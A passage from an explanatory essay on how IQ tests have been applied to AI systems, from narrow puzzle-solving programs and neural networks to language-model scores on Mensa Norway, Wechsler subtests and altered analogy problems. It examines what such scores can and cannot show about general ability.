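6. Check the rule on the remaining terms. 2 × 9 − 1 = 17 and 2 × 17 − 1 = 33, so it holds.
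7. Apply it once more. 2 × 33 − 1 = 65.

The inventive part of the task was thinking of what kind of rule might produce the numbers, and that was done before the test began. To solve a harder-looking series such as 0, 1, 3, 6, 11, 19, the program needed only one more rule in its list, which was to add the two previous numbers and then 2. This gives 32 as the next number.

Sanghi and Dowe gave the program twelve tests. It scored above 100 on eight, and its best result was 112.5, on a test from a popular book by the psychologist Hans Eysenck. It scored only 84, 60 and 59 on three tests from websites. Its average was 96. It did well on questions about numbers and patterns but badly on those that required general knowledge or an understanding of language.

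No psychologist would certify the program's IQ score of 96. Most of the tests came from a paperback or the internet, so their norms may have been unreliable. A person also had to retype most of the questions in a format the program could read, and a small change in the format could make it fail. These are fair objections to calling the program average, but they don't show that the tests measure a program's intelligence. The program found the right answers by itself on the questions it could take, and a person with the same total would have received the same IQ.

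The program had not seen these particular tests before, as Dowe and Hernández-Orallo point out. Contamination, the presence of test questions in what a system learned from, is therefore not the only way to get a misleading score. It can be enough that the types of question recur. (The program even did slightly better than people on the C-test, a series test that researchers had derived from the theory of computation.)

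The spread of the program's scores would have exposed it. Sanghi and Dowe remark that it would be abnormal to score over 120 on one IQ test and under 50 on another. Their program's best and worst scores are more than 53 points apart, a gap very few people would show. Someone who saw only its score of 112.5 would not have known about the gap.

### Programs for one kind of question

Four decades earlier, *A Heuristic Program to Solve Geometric-Analogy Problems* (Evans, 1964) described ANALOGY, a program that answered questions of the form "A is to B as C is to which of these?", where each letter stands for a line drawing. Evans chose these questions partly because they were widely thought to require considerable intelligence, and universities used them in admission tests.

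In one example, drawing A shows a dot above a triangle that has a rectangle inside it. Drawing B shows the same rectangle to the left of the same triangle. ANALOGY first splits each drawing into objects and records how they are related, such as that the rectangle is inside the triangle and the dot is above both. It then writes a rule that turns A into B by removing the dot and moving the rectangle to the left of the triangle. Drawing C contains different shapes, so the program loosens the rule just enough to apply to C, replacing "rectangle" and "triangle" with "inner object" and "outer object". The loosened rule must still turn A into B, and must turn C into exactly one of the answers. If several rules pass, the program picks the strongest, which is roughly the one that has lost the least detail.

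What ANALOGY did can reasonably be called reasoning by analogy. The half of the program that found the rules didn't use the geometric meanings of "inside" or "above", so in principle it might have worked on other material. But the program answered only this type of question, and Evans had to describe every drawing to it by hand as a list of coordinates, a task he expected a simple scanning program to take over. A narrow program can do some real reasoning, but its test score doesn't measure how far that reasoning extends.

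*Computer Models Solving Intelligence Test Problems*, a 2016 survey by Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, covers about thirty computer models that took intelligence tests, from ANALOGY to Spaun, a simulated brain of 2.5 million neurons. Half of the models had appeared since 2011. Very few could take more than one kind of test. Programmers had built part or most of the solution into many of the models by hand, which was easier when the test was more specific.

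Hernández-Orallo and colleagues conclude that comparing a model's total score with people's reveals little about how hard the problem is, because people are general-purpose systems and most of the models could do only one thing. They also warn against the "big switch", a small program that identifies the type of question and passes it to one of many specialised solvers. Sanghi's program was a switch of this kind with two solvers. Adding more question types to a test would not catch a big switch, because a programmer can always add another solver. They therefore recommend tests that generate new problems, including new combinations of old types.

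They do not dismiss intelligence tests for machines altogether. They think the models can help psychologists understand human thinking, especially when a model's results match people's even though nobody designed it to work as people do. Systematic differences between models and people can also be informative, for instance about what the tests measure. They admit that they may disagree among themselves about whether the tests are useful for evaluating AI.

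### Filling in the missing part of a photograph

In the programs described so far, a programmer supplied the method. A neural network develops its own method by adjusting millions of internal numbers until its output fits a set of examples. One kind of network can solve matrix puzzles even though its training examples included none.

Hua and Kunda (2019), in *Modeling Gestalt Visual Reasoning on the Raven's Progressive Matrices Intelligence Test*, used a neural network trained to fill in masked parts of photographs of objects with plausible content. They gave it a Raven's puzzle as a single picture with one part missing. The network filled in the empty cell, and their program compared the result with each answer using the network's internal representations, then chose the most similar one.

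On Raven's Coloured Progressive Matrices, the version for children, this network got 27 of 36 questions right, where guessing would give 6. That equals the average for nine-year-olds, but the score is somewhat inflated because Hua and Kunda picked the point in training when the network did best. Networks of the same design trained on other pictures did much worse, getting 18 right after training on textures, 17 on scenes and 11 on celebrity faces.

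Examiners check for suspicious results on this test by comparing a person's scores on its three sets of questions with those of other people who reached the same total. For a total of 27 the norm is 10, 10 and 7, which is what the network scored, so its result passed the check. Its scores looked suspicious only on the longer version for adults, where it scored near chance on two middle sets and surprisingly well on the last, which is supposed to be the hardest.

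In *The minimal computational substrate of fluid intelligence*, Nelson, Mole and colleagues (2024) tested LaMa, a newer network for the same task. LaMa had learned only from masked photographs of natural scenes, but without practice it reached human-level scores on a short form of Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices, which doctors use to test fluid intelligence. Questions that were harder for people were generally harder for LaMa too. When the researchers damaged its ability to combine patterns across the whole picture, it made errors typical of patients with damage to the right frontal lobe. They estimate that LaMa has about the capacity of a fruit fly's nervous system, and suggest that the test may have computationally simple solutions that need no abstract reasoning.

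Hua and Kunda, however, regard the sense of how a pattern continues as an important part of how people solve these puzzles, alongside deliberate reasoning. If so, LaMa may share one component of human test performance, and its human-like errors would not be a coincidence. This is compatible with the low estimate of its general ability, because LaMa can only fill in pictures, while a person who continues patterns well usually also has language, memory and plans.

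### Familiar rules and unfamiliar values

Most networks that solve matrix puzzles have practised on more of them than any person could. In *Measuring abstract reasoning in neural networks* (2018), Barrett, Hill and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, asked how much such a network learns beyond its examples. They wrote a program that generates puzzles from triples of a relation, an object and an attribute. "Progression, shape, colour", for instance, gives a grid in which the shapes get steadily darker or lighter. Each puzzle combined up to four triples and offered eight possible answers, so random guessing would be right 12.5 per cent of the time.

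The networks trained on 1.2 million of these puzzles. On new puzzles of the same kind, a standard image-recognition network got 42 per cent right, and one the researchers designed to compare the cells of the grid in pairs got 62.6 per cent.

They then separated the training puzzles from the test puzzles by content. In one experiment, the training puzzles used only the lower half of the range of values for colour and size, and the test puzzles used only the upper half. The rules stayed the same. The network got 69.3 per cent of new puzzles right within the trained range and 17.2 per cent beyond it. It also failed when a familiar rule applied to a feature that no rule had governed in training. When that feature was the colour of shapes, it scored exactly at chance. It did better with familiar pieces in new combinations.

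Barrett and colleagues also trained the network to name the relations, objects and attributes in each puzzle. Its score within the trained range rose from 69.3 to 93.6 per cent, but its score beyond that range fell from 17.2 to 15.5 per cent. A rising score can therefore look like impressive progress in abstract reasoning even when the network gets no better at puzzles outside its trained range.

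The network may have failed partly because it misread shades and sizes outside the range it was trained on. Barrett and colleagues note that puzzles outside that range have the same abstract structure as puzzles with values between the trained ones, which the network handled well. They gave no formal human baseline, but in informal trials people with a lot of practice could score over 80 per cent, while some newcomers often struggled. Still, Barrett and colleagues point out that someone who has mastered a rule for the colour of lines should find it easy to apply the same rule to shapes.

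Later networks solved nearly all of the familiar puzzles. Małkiński and Mańdziuk (2025) compare several of these networks, including their own, PoNG, in *Advancing Generalization Across a Variety of Abstract Visual Reasoning Tasks*. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for each, along with the 2018 network's.

| Network | Same kind of puzzle as in training | Values between those trained on | Values beyond the trained range |
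|---|---|---|---|
| Barrett and colleagues' network | 62.6 | 64.4 | 17.2 |
| Slot-Abstractor | 91.5 | 91.6 | 39.3 |
| PoNG | 98.1 | 75.2 | 19.9 |
| DRNet | 99.1 | 83.8 | 22.2 |

DRNet's score rose to nearly perfect on familiar material but by only five points on unfamiliar material. Slot-Abstractor, which separates each picture into objects before working on the relations between them, gained more on unfamiliar material, so the gap depends on the network's design. The gap has not closed, and Eren, Ezquerro and Özdenizci still counted it among the field's central problems in *Object-Centric Differentiable Logic Networks for Abstract Visual Reasoning* (November 2026).

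A network can even do well without looking at the puzzle. The creators of RAVEN, another large collection of generated matrix puzzles, made each wrong answer by changing a feature of the right one, so the right answer tended to have the most in common with the others. *Evaluating Understanding on Conceptual Abstraction Benchmarks* (2022) cites networks that saw only the answer choices and got over 90 per cent right. People, who could see the grid, averaged 84 per cent. Researchers fixed this flaw, and other networks have since beaten 84 per cent on the fixed versions, so a high score doesn't require the shortcut. But a high score on the original version doesn't show whether a network used the shortcut or worked out the rule.

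### S.F. and the 80 digits

People can also specialise in a test with enough practice. In *Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (1980), K. Anders Ericsson, William Chase and Steve Faloon reported on a student called S.F. whose memory span for digits rose from 7 to 79 after more than 230 hours of practice. Most people manage between five and nine on this task, which is part of the Wechsler scales.

*Skilled Memory* (Chase and Ericsson, 1980) explains how S.F. did it. He had an average memory, and average intelligence for a college student. An experimenter read him random digits, one per second, and he repeated them in order. The next list was one digit longer if he was correct and one digit shorter if he made a mistake. He practised for about an hour a day, two to five days a week, for two years.

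S.F.'s digit span jumped on the fifth day, a day after he had explained that he had reached his limit. He was a good long-distance runner and had begun to treat the digits as running times, so 3492 became 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. Later he added ages for groups that could not be times, so 896 became the age of a very old man, 89.6 years. Another student, who never found such a system, hardly improved and gave up after a couple of weeks.

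S.F.'s span for consonants was still about 7, so his short-term memory in general had not changed. He had learned to connect digits to something he already knew very well. A psychologist who interpreted his digit span in the usual way would have credited him with an astonishing memory.

### When specialisation explains a score

Specialisation explains a score if the system has a skill that covers the test's questions and little else. S.F. is a curiosity because few people would spend 250 hours on digits, and the norms of a test can safely ignore them. A developer can give a program millions of practice questions, which changes what the score is worth as evidence. In terms of odds:

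odds of general ability after a high score = odds before × P(high score | general ability) / P(high score | no general ability)

Suppose that nine in ten generally able test takers reach a certain score, but only one in 100 of the others do. Reaching that score then multiplies the odds that a test taker is generally able by 90. If the others have all trained for the test and nine in ten of them reach the score too, the odds don't change. The narrow systems show that machines without general ability can be very likely to score high, so a high score is not sufficient evidence of general ability.

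They do not show what that probability is for a language model trained on a huge variety of text. No programmer gave such a model a list of rules for number series, and the same model may also draft contracts and find faults in programs, so it is not just a 960-line puzzle solver. It could have reached its score through reasoning that it also uses elsewhere. But its training text may include many puzzle books and worked solutions, and training on enough of them might produce something like a big switch that nobody designed. If so, the model should make more mistakes when the wording or range of a question changes but the reasoning stays the same. Researchers have given language models altered questions to test this.

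Knowing what a model trained on helps, but it does not establish how the model passed a test. LaMa had no practice on matrix puzzles and still found a narrow method for solving them, so another model could do the same even if its developer truthfully says it never saw the test.

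## What language models score, and how the scores are made

Many of the IQ scores that news outlets report for language models come from one website, Tracking AI, which the television producer Maxim Lott created. It gives chatbots two IQ tests. One is Mensa Norway's free online test of matrix puzzles. The other is the Offline Test, whose questions Lott does not publish. According to The Deep Dive's *OpenAI’s Latest Chatbot Aces IQ Test*, he added it in 2024, when OpenAI's model o1 did so well on the Mensa test that people suspected the questions were in its training data.

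Mensa makes modest claims for the public test. Mensa Norway's *IQ Test* page warns that the test is no substitute for a professional one, and its *IQ testing* page describes it as unauthorised but still a good indication of a person's IQ. Mensa International's *Mensa IQ Challenge* uses the same test "for entertainment purposes only" and adds that people commonly get different scores on different attempts.

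### Putting the puzzles into words

Lott first showed the Mensa Norway puzzles to chatbots as pictures, and all the chatbots failed. GPT-4 did too poorly to get a score, but he noticed that it sometimes reasoned correctly about a grid it had misread. As Lott (2024) explains in *AIs ranked by IQ*, he then described all 35 puzzles in words, precisely enough that a clever blind person could in theory have drawn them. GPT-4 took this version twice and averaged 13 correct answers, which earns an IQ of 85.

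The test did understate what the system can do here, because trouble reading images had hidden some of its ability to reason. But whoever writes the description also does part of the task for the model, by separating the picture into shapes and naming their features, much as Evans did by hand for his 1964 analogy program. A person looking at a grid has to notice which features matter, such as the shading of a shape or the direction of a line. Mensa Norway's scale is for people who look at pictures, so a chatbot's score on the written version compares its performance with people's performance on a somewhat different task.

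Tracking AI now lists "verbal" entries, which receive text, separately from "vision" entries, which receive images, even when both use the same model. According to Lott's *About TrackingAI*, the main score is normally the average of a model's seven most recent runs. Averaging reduces the effect of luck but hides how much the runs differ, and the site released no margin of error with its scores in 2025. People take the test once and have 25 minutes, a limit that hardly constrains a program.

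According to Lott's *Frequently Asked Questions* page, if a chatbot refuses to answer, the site asks the same question ten times. If it still refuses, the site scores the chatbot's most recent answer from an earlier run. It is unclear whether this rule applies to the IQ tests. Lott seems to have written it for the site's other project, a quiz about political opinions, and chatbots have little reason to refuse a puzzle about shapes. If the rule does apply, part of an IQ score could come from an older run.

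Lott's description of the method prints only one prompt in full, and it belongs to the political quiz. It asks the chatbot to choose one of four answers, from "Strongly Disagree" to "Strongly Agree". CryptoSlate's *OpenAI's o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test*, from April 2025, mistook this for the prompt of the IQ test, but matrix puzzles can't be answered on an agreement scale. The wording of the real prompt could affect the scores, for example if it tells one model to reason at length and lets another answer at once.

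### From 85 to 150 in two years

In March 2024, Anthropic's Claude 3 became the first model to pass 100 on the written version of the public test. Scores then rose quickly. *IQ Progression of Large Language Models* (Jaš, 2025) found a pronounced upward trend on both tests in the site's past results. The table shows the leading models' scores, as reported by Lott, The Deep Dive, CryptoSlate, Analytics Vidhya's *IQ of AI* and the Taiwanese news site ETtoday (*AI智商天花板再刷新！GPT-5.6離線測試IQ達136 比99%人類還高*, 2026). A dash means the report gave no score for that test.

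| Date | Model | Public test | Offline Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | GPT-4 | 85 | – |
| Autumn 2024 | o1 | 25 of 35 correct | – |
| April 2025 | o3 | 136 | 116 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 147 | – |
| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 150 | – |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | – | 130 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 136 |

The 150 is not a score that a person could get from Mensa Norway, whose scale runs only from 85 to 145. Tracking AI reports scores up to 151 on the same test. Lott's early post suggests where the extra points come from. Near the bottom of the scale he found that each puzzle was worth three IQ points, and he used this to estimate scores below 85, which Mensa Norway refuses to give:

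IQ = 85 + 3 × (correct answers − 13)

Each puzzle has six possible answers, so someone who guesses gets 35/6, or about 5.8, right on average. The formula converts this to 63.5, the figure Lott gives for guessing. It converts a perfect 35 to 85 + 3 × 22 = 151, the site's upper limit. Tracking AI does not state its conversion, but it appears to use the same linear formula all the way up to a perfect score, past the point where Mensa Norway stops.

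On that line, o3's score of 136 means 30 correct answers out of 35, and GPT-5.4 Pro's 150 means an average of 34.7 over seven runs, or two or three mistakes in 245 answers. The rise from 136 to 150 is therefore fewer than five more puzzles solved, all of a kind that o3 could usually solve. CryptoSlate's *GPT-5.4 Pro jumps to 150 IQ on MESNA Norway test* presents this rise as a sign that progress is accelerating.

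On a normal curve, about one person in 2,300 has an IQ of 150 or higher. A norming sample of 2,000 people would probably include one such person or none, which is too few to show how many puzzles people at that level solve. The difference between 145 and 150 here comes from extending a line, which can be done without measuring anyone at that level. GPT-5.4 Pro did solve nearly all the puzzles, but its exact rank among humans is unknown.

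### A perfect score of 136

The Offline Test has a lower maximum score, with Tracking AI able to report no higher than 136. Several versions of GPT-5.6 reached that maximum, including the one that received images. Claude Fable 5 scored 130, and the next models scored about 117 to 123. ETtoday called GPT-5.6 the first model to score above 130 on this test.

A score of 136 shows only that GPT-5.6 could solve every puzzle on the test. It might have solved much harder puzzles of the same kind, or it might have failed one that was slightly harder. The score also doesn't place it below GPT-5.4 Pro, which scored 150, because the two scores come from different tests with different maximum scores. Lott advises comparing models only on the same test and in the same format. He adds that a test can't separate models that have reached its maximum score, and that the scores don't guarantee performance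 on a user's own tasks.

In 2024 Lott predicted that AI systems would start to score above 140 in 2026. They did so slightly earlier on the public test, but they can never do so on the Offline Test, however much they improve. Extending the trend of past scores, as Jaš does, runs into the same problem, because the curve has to flatten from 2026 when there are no more questions to get right.

It is also unclear how offline scores compare with human scores. Lott does not explain in his description of the site how the Offline Test converts correct answers into IQ points, or whether a norming sample of people ever took it. CryptoSlate reports that the test has 100 questions, but the same article confused the two prompts. Without norms, 136 is just the number assigned to a perfect result. It may be roughly right, but readers cannot check it.

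### Does the gap between the tests measure contamination?

In April 2025, o3 scored 20 points lower on the Offline Test than on the public one. This difference measures the effect of contamination only if a test taker who had seen neither test would get the same IQ on both. That isn't true at the top of the two scales, where a model that answered every question correctly would score 151 on one test and 136 on the other, a gap of 15 points even without contamination.

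CryptoSlate's other figures from the same month make the gap harder still to interpret:

| Model | Public test | Offline Test | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 136 | 116 | 20 |
| o1 Pro, text | 122 | 107 | 15 |
| o1 Pro, images | 86 | 97 | −11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 106 | 97 | 9 |
| GPT-4o | 95 | 64 | 31 |

The gaps in the last column vary too much to be explained by the Offline Test being harder by a fixed amount. Something else differs between the models, and contamination is one possible cause. GPT-4o has the largest gap, but its offline score of 64 is about what blind guessing would get on the public scale, so we can infer very little about its ability from that score or from the gap.

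With text, o1 Pro scored 15 points higher on the public test than on the Offline Test, but with images it scored 11 points higher on the Offline Test. Two possible explanations fit these scores. Its training data may have included written discussions of the public puzzles, which would help it more with a description than with a picture. Or the public pictures may be harder for a model to make out.

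To estimate the effect of contamination from the gap, someone would have to give both tests to the same group of people who had seen neither. If these people scored 12 points lower on the Offline Test, only 8 points of o3's 20-point gap would need another explanation. Lott reports no such comparison.

A model can't recite answers to questions that were never published, so the offline scores of 116 for o3 and 136 for GPT-5.6 are good evidence that these models solve puzzles they have not memorised. The questions may not stay secret, though, since every run sends them to a company's servers, where Lott can't control what happens to them. More importantly, keeping the questions secret doesn't prevent a model from using ready-made methods for the same type of question, like those in Sanghi's program.

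### Models on the Wechsler scale

Tracking AI uses one kind of puzzle, so unlike a Wechsler battery, it can't show whether a model is good at some mental tasks and bad at others. In *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (2026), Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues gave most of the fourth edition of the Wechsler adult scale to six models of the 2024 generation.

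Galatzer-Levy and colleagues turned the questions into text or images. Trained clinical psychologists marked the answers by the official rules. The models took four verbal subtests (Similarities, Vocabulary, Information and Comprehension), three working memory subtests (Digit Span, Arithmetic and Letter-Number Sequencing) and four visual subtests (Matrix Reasoning, Visual Puzzles, Figure Weights and Picture Completion). The researchers left out Block Design, Coding and Cancellation, which require a hand to move blocks or a pencil, so they could not calculate a score for processing speed, one of the four parts of the overall IQ. The scores below use the IQ scale.

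| Model | Verbal comprehension | Working memory | Perceptual reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 136 | 150 | 50 |
| GPT-4o | 141 | 150 | 58 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 114 | 139 | 50 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 141 | 145 | 50 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 138 | 150 | 52 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 145 | 145 | 81 |

GPT-4o scored in the top one per cent on verbal questions and the bottom one per cent on visual ones, a profile that hardly any person has. The average of its three scores, 116, would suggest a fairly bright person with no particular weakness. Even within the verbal part, Gemini 1.5 Flash reached the highest possible score for general knowledge but only the 9th percentile for vocabulary, whereas people who know that many facts almost always know what words mean.

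A human examiner would take these gaps as a reason not to rely on an overall score, and that seems right here too. The gaps are also a reason not to substitute matrix puzzles for a full battery when testing a model. GPT-4o got the lowest mark on the usual scale in the Matrix Reasoning subtest, and that result alone would have given a completely wrong idea of its vocabulary.

The working-memory scores have a different problem. In Digit Span, a person has to remember digits that an examiner has read out. A language model receives the digits as text and can still consult them while it answers, which is closer to copying from a page than to remembering. The person and the model are therefore doing different tasks, even though the same marking rules apply to both. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues acknowledge this problem in general terms, cautioning that people and models may do the same task by very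 different mechanisms.

The visual results are now out of date. The same paper reports tests of later models on new puzzles that its team modelled on Wechsler's, with many more difficulty levels. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash got 29 per cent of the matrix-style patterns right and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 80 per cent, where guessing would give 20. In one subtest, given once in words and once in pictures, models had to choose which shapes would balance a scale. Gemini 1.5 Pro got 62 per cent right in words and 28 per cent in pictures, while Gemini 3.1 Pro got 97 per cent in both.

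Galatzer-Levy and colleagues still argue that there is an architectural bottleneck in visual reasoning, and say that models' ability to organise what is in a picture has largely stagnated. Their evidence is a subtest in which the model must spot what is missing from a scene. Gemini 1.5 Flash and 2.5 Flash both scored 53 per cent, but the next three models scored 63, 69 and 80 per cent. Progress came later on this subtest than elsewhere, which is weak evidence of a fundamental limit. GPT-5.6 scored equally well on text and images at Tracking AI, which also suggests that poor vision is now a much smaller handicap on tests of this kind.

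### Eighteen models and fourteen kinds of question

*Evaluating the Intelligence of large language models* (Abdelkarim and colleagues, 2025) may be the most systematic use of IQ questions on language models. It tested 18 models on 14 sections, some verbal and some visual, and reported results by question type as well as an overall IQ. Mean IQ rose with model size, from 89 for the smallest to 131 for the large ones. This fits the idea that such scores roughly reflect the computing power behind a model.

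The results by section were much less regular. GPT-4 answered 79 per cent of the verbal questions correctly but only 53 per cent of the numerical ones, whereas Sanghi's program was good with numbers and poor with language. IQ was about 125 on text and about 103 on pictures. The models got at most 20 per cent of the missing-number questions right. Larger models improved more on some types of question than on others.

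Abdelkarim and colleagues also had a second model criticise the first model's answer, then let the first reconsider. The best models gained only a few points this way. The method makes their scores harder to compare with people's, since a person who consulted a colleague during an IQ test would be cheating. With AI systems there is no obvious line between the test taker and its aids, because the two models may be copies of the same program and a company could sell them as one product.

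Their case for IQ tests as a benchmark is practical. The tests are standardised, they come with human results to compare against, and researchers can repeat them over the years to follow progress. These are advantages over the many AI benchmarks that have no human baseline. But when a test stays the same for years, its questions spread across the internet, and Tracking AI's two ceilings show how soon it can become too easy. The breakdown by section seems more useful than the total, because someone who wants help with numerical work learns more from the 20 per cent than from an IQ of 131.

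### An IQ without an IQ test

The entrepreneur Ryan Shea's website AI IQ, which started in 2026, also places language models on the bell curve of human IQ scores. VentureBeat's *AI IQ is here* (2026) reports that in mid-May 2026 the site ranked OpenAI's GPT-5.5 first with about 136, followed by Anthropic's Opus 4.7 with 132, and GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with 131 each.

AI IQ calculates these models' scores from their results on 12 AI benchmarks, which are sets of tasks that researchers designed to compare AI systems. None of the models took an IQ test to get its score. AI IQ converts each benchmark result into IQ points with a curve that Shea drew by hand, based on Shea's judgement rather than a norming sample. It then groups the results into four dimensions and averages them.

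A model's IQ score can depend heavily on the designer's judgement, as an invented example shows. Suppose a curve converts 30 per cent on a benchmark to an IQ of 100 and 70 per cent to 130, with a straight line in between. A model that scores 60 per cent then gets an IQ of 122.5. If the designer decides that 70 per cent should convert to 145 instead, the model's IQ rises to almost 134, although nothing about people or models has changed. There is no measurement that shows which curve is right.

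It is hard to tell from AI IQ scores whether the top models are close in ability, although VentureBeat describes the gap between them as smaller than ever. A curve that flattens near the top would give similar scores to models with very different benchmark results. The order of the models is more reliable than the distances between them, but it can also change with how AI IQ combines the benchmarks.

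Shea's 12 varied benchmarks probably measure a model's usefulness better than 35 grids of shapes do. The problem is calling the result an IQ, because readers know roughly what an IQ of 136 means for a person and will assume it means the same for a model. At least four models have now received a score of 136, each for something different. GPT-4 Turbo got it on Wechsler's verbal questions, o3 for solving about 30 of 35 public puzzles, GPT-5.6 for a perfect score on an offline test, and GPT-5.5 on benchmarks that no norming sample has taken.

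### Who marks the answers

Matrix puzzles are easy to mark because the answer is a letter, but open questions need a marker with rules. Scientific American's *I Gave ChatGPT an IQ Test. Here's What I Discovered* describes how a psychologist gave Wechsler's verbal subtests to an early ChatGPT. Someone who explains "gadget" as a thing like their phone earns one point, and someone who calls it a small tool for a specific task earns two. ChatGPT's definitions often went beyond what the manual requires, so it received full marks. This rule works if people who give fuller answers understand the word better. It is less reliable for chatbots because developers train them to give full answers to almost everything.

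Marking can also go wrong in more serious ways. Reddy (2025), in *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation*, scored models' answers to questions from human ability tests both as right or wrong and by a judge's grades. The two sets of scores contradicted each other. Reddy concludes that psychologists' theories of human intelligence do not fit language models, and that humans and models can't be compared on the same scale.

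A simpler explanation is that the two marking methods treat the same correct answer differently. A program that accepts only the exact word "Paris" will reject "The capital of France is Paris", while a judge who expects an explanation may give the single word a low grade, though both answers show the same knowledge. Reddy's paper supports this explanation, because its own example with the answer "Paris" contradicts its table of results. The models may still differ from people as deeply as Reddy believes, but a disagreement between marking methods over a correct answer can't establish that.

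## What happens when the questions are changed

Even a model that has never seen a test's questions may have a ready-made method for answering them. Researchers can check for this by changing how the questions look, keeping the reasoning they require the same, and comparing the scores. If the model does much worse on the altered questions, its original score probably depended on familiarity with the usual form. If it does about as well, it more likely has an ability that extends beyond that form.

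An alteration can also make a question harder for everybody. A good experiment therefore gives both versions to people as well, and subtracts their loss from the model's:

unexplained fall = model's fall − people's fall

If a model loses 30 points when the questions are altered and people lose 5, the model's extra 25-point loss needs a separate explanation. The model may have relied on familiarity with the original questions. The altered questions may also require a minor skill, such as accurate counting, that people have and the model lacks. The best-known dispute about altered questions is over which explanation is right.

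### One analogy in two alphabets

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter devised letter-string analogies as a simple way to study how people reason by analogy. In a typical problem, a b c d changes to a b c e, and the solver has to change i j k l in the same way. Most people answer i j k m, because the last letter has moved one place along the alphabet. There is no single correct answer, since someone could read the rule as "replace the last letter with e" and answer i j k e, but people generally agree on the more abstract rule.

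For the altered version, Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, shuffled the 26 letters into a new alphabet and showed it to the solver along with the question. Its first 14 letters are:

x y l k w b f z t n j r q a

Suppose x y l k now changes to x y l w, and the solver has to change t n j r in the same way.

1. In this alphabet w comes straight after k, so the rule is the same as before: the last letter moves one place along.
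2. The last letter of t n j r is r, and q comes straight after it.
3. The answer is t n j q.

A solver who used the ordinary alphabet by mistake would answer t n j s. In a harder variant, the last letter moves forward two places, so x y l k becomes x y l b, and t n j r becomes t n j a. The analogy is the same in both alphabets, but the solver has to look up the order of the new one, whereas most people know the ordinary one by heart.

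### GPT-3 against students

The dispute began when Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, compared OpenAI's GPT-3 with students at the University of California, Los Angeles. They used letter strings in the ordinary alphabet and a new type of matrix puzzle with digits instead of shapes. In an easy one, the rows might be 2 3 4, 3 4 5, and 4 5 followed by a blank, where the answer is 6. The matrix puzzles followed the rules of Raven's matrices, but Webb and colleagues wrote them from scratch, so GPT-3 could not have seen them in training.

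GPT-3 beat the average of 40 students on every type of digit matrix. Its odds of answering correctly were 1.88 times the students' when they had to produce the answer, and 6.27 times when they could choose from a list. On a problem that a student had a 50 per cent chance of solving, GPT-3 would have a 65 per cent chance in the first case and an 86 per cent chance in the second. The students' scores varied a good deal, and the best student made no mistakes. On letter strings, GPT-3's odds were 1.76 times those of 57 students. GPT-3 and the students also tended to make more mistakes on the same types of problem, with a correlation of 0.39 across types of matrix and 0.70 across types of letter string.

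Webb and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 had developed a general ability to reason by analogy without direct training. They argued in part that because people's scores on verbal, spatial and mathematical analogies are highly correlated, GPT-3's success on digit matrices suggests that it has the core capabilities behind analogy. This assumes that these scores are also correlated in language models.

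### The altered versions

Hodel and West replied with problems that used a shuffled alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell (2024) ran the fullest set of tests in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They gave 14 letter-string problems to each of 263 people recruited online. Some problems used the ordinary alphabet, some used an alphabet with 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters out of place, and some used an invented sequence of symbols. GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered the same kinds of problem.

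The table gives the percentage of correct answers across all the alphabets. A "twist" is a further difference between the example and the target, such as doubled letters or reversed order.

| Problem | People | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No twist | 75.4 | 48.8 | 35.0 | 45.2 |
| One twist | 35.8 | 33.3 | 17.5 | 27.1 |
| Two twists | 31.7 | 19.4 | 13.1 | 21.9 |
| Three twists | 26.0 | 16.0 | 7.8 | 19.5 |

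On problems without a twist, people did about equally well in every alphabet, while the models' scores dropped sharply, most of all with symbols. The contrast is weaker on the harder problems because people did badly on those even in the ordinary alphabet. (GPT-3's score for one twist leaves out the symbol problems, which makes it look closer to people than it was.)

Lewis and Mitchell then gave digit matrices to another 301 people. In one altered version, the blank could be anywhere in the grid instead of always at the bottom right, and the other used symbols instead of digits.

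| | Original | Blank moved | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.5 | 77.1 | 70.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 81.3 | 48.0 | 79.0 |
| GPT-4 | 81.0 | 47.7 | 79.2 |

GPT-4 scored above the average person on the original puzzles but far below when the blank was moved. Its score fell 33.3 points while people's rose 5.6, a drop of 38.9 points relative to people. When the puzzles used symbols, the relative drop was only 0.7 points.

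GPT-4 did understand where the blank was, since it gave the right position in all nine cases when Lewis and Mitchell asked. A likelier explanation is that a blank in the last cell turns the puzzle into a text to continue, which is what language models learn to do in training. With the blank in the middle, the model also has to use what comes after it. The result with symbols counts in the models' favour, because it shows that they had picked up patterns that did not depend on digits. (Puzzles with rising or falling digits had no symbol version, since symbols have no natural order.)

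Even the order of the answers can affect a model's score. In one of the original tests, GPT-4 had to decide which of two short stories was analogous to a third. It chose correctly on 16 of 18 problems when the right story came first, but on only 11 when the right story came second. Lewis and Mitchell repeated the test with new participants and found that order strongly affected GPT-4's answers but not people's.

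### Was it only counting?

In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) respond to the letter-string results that Lewis and Mitchell first reported in early 2024. They argue that the shuffled alphabet tests two skills at once. The solver has to see the analogy and also count accurately to work out each letter's position in an unfamiliar list. Language models were known to count badly. If GPT-4 failed for that reason, its low score would be a poor measure of its ability to reason by analogy.

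To test this, they gave problems in Hodel and West's alphabet to 196 people, to GPT-4, and to a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. People clearly outperformed plain GPT-4. The version with code did about as well as people, and chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about half the time (P = 0.496). Nobody had told GPT-4 to use code, and it did so only to find the positions of letters. In 46 per cent of its errors, the version with code had followed a simpler but valid rule, compared with 39 per cent of people's errors in Lewis and Mitchell's study.

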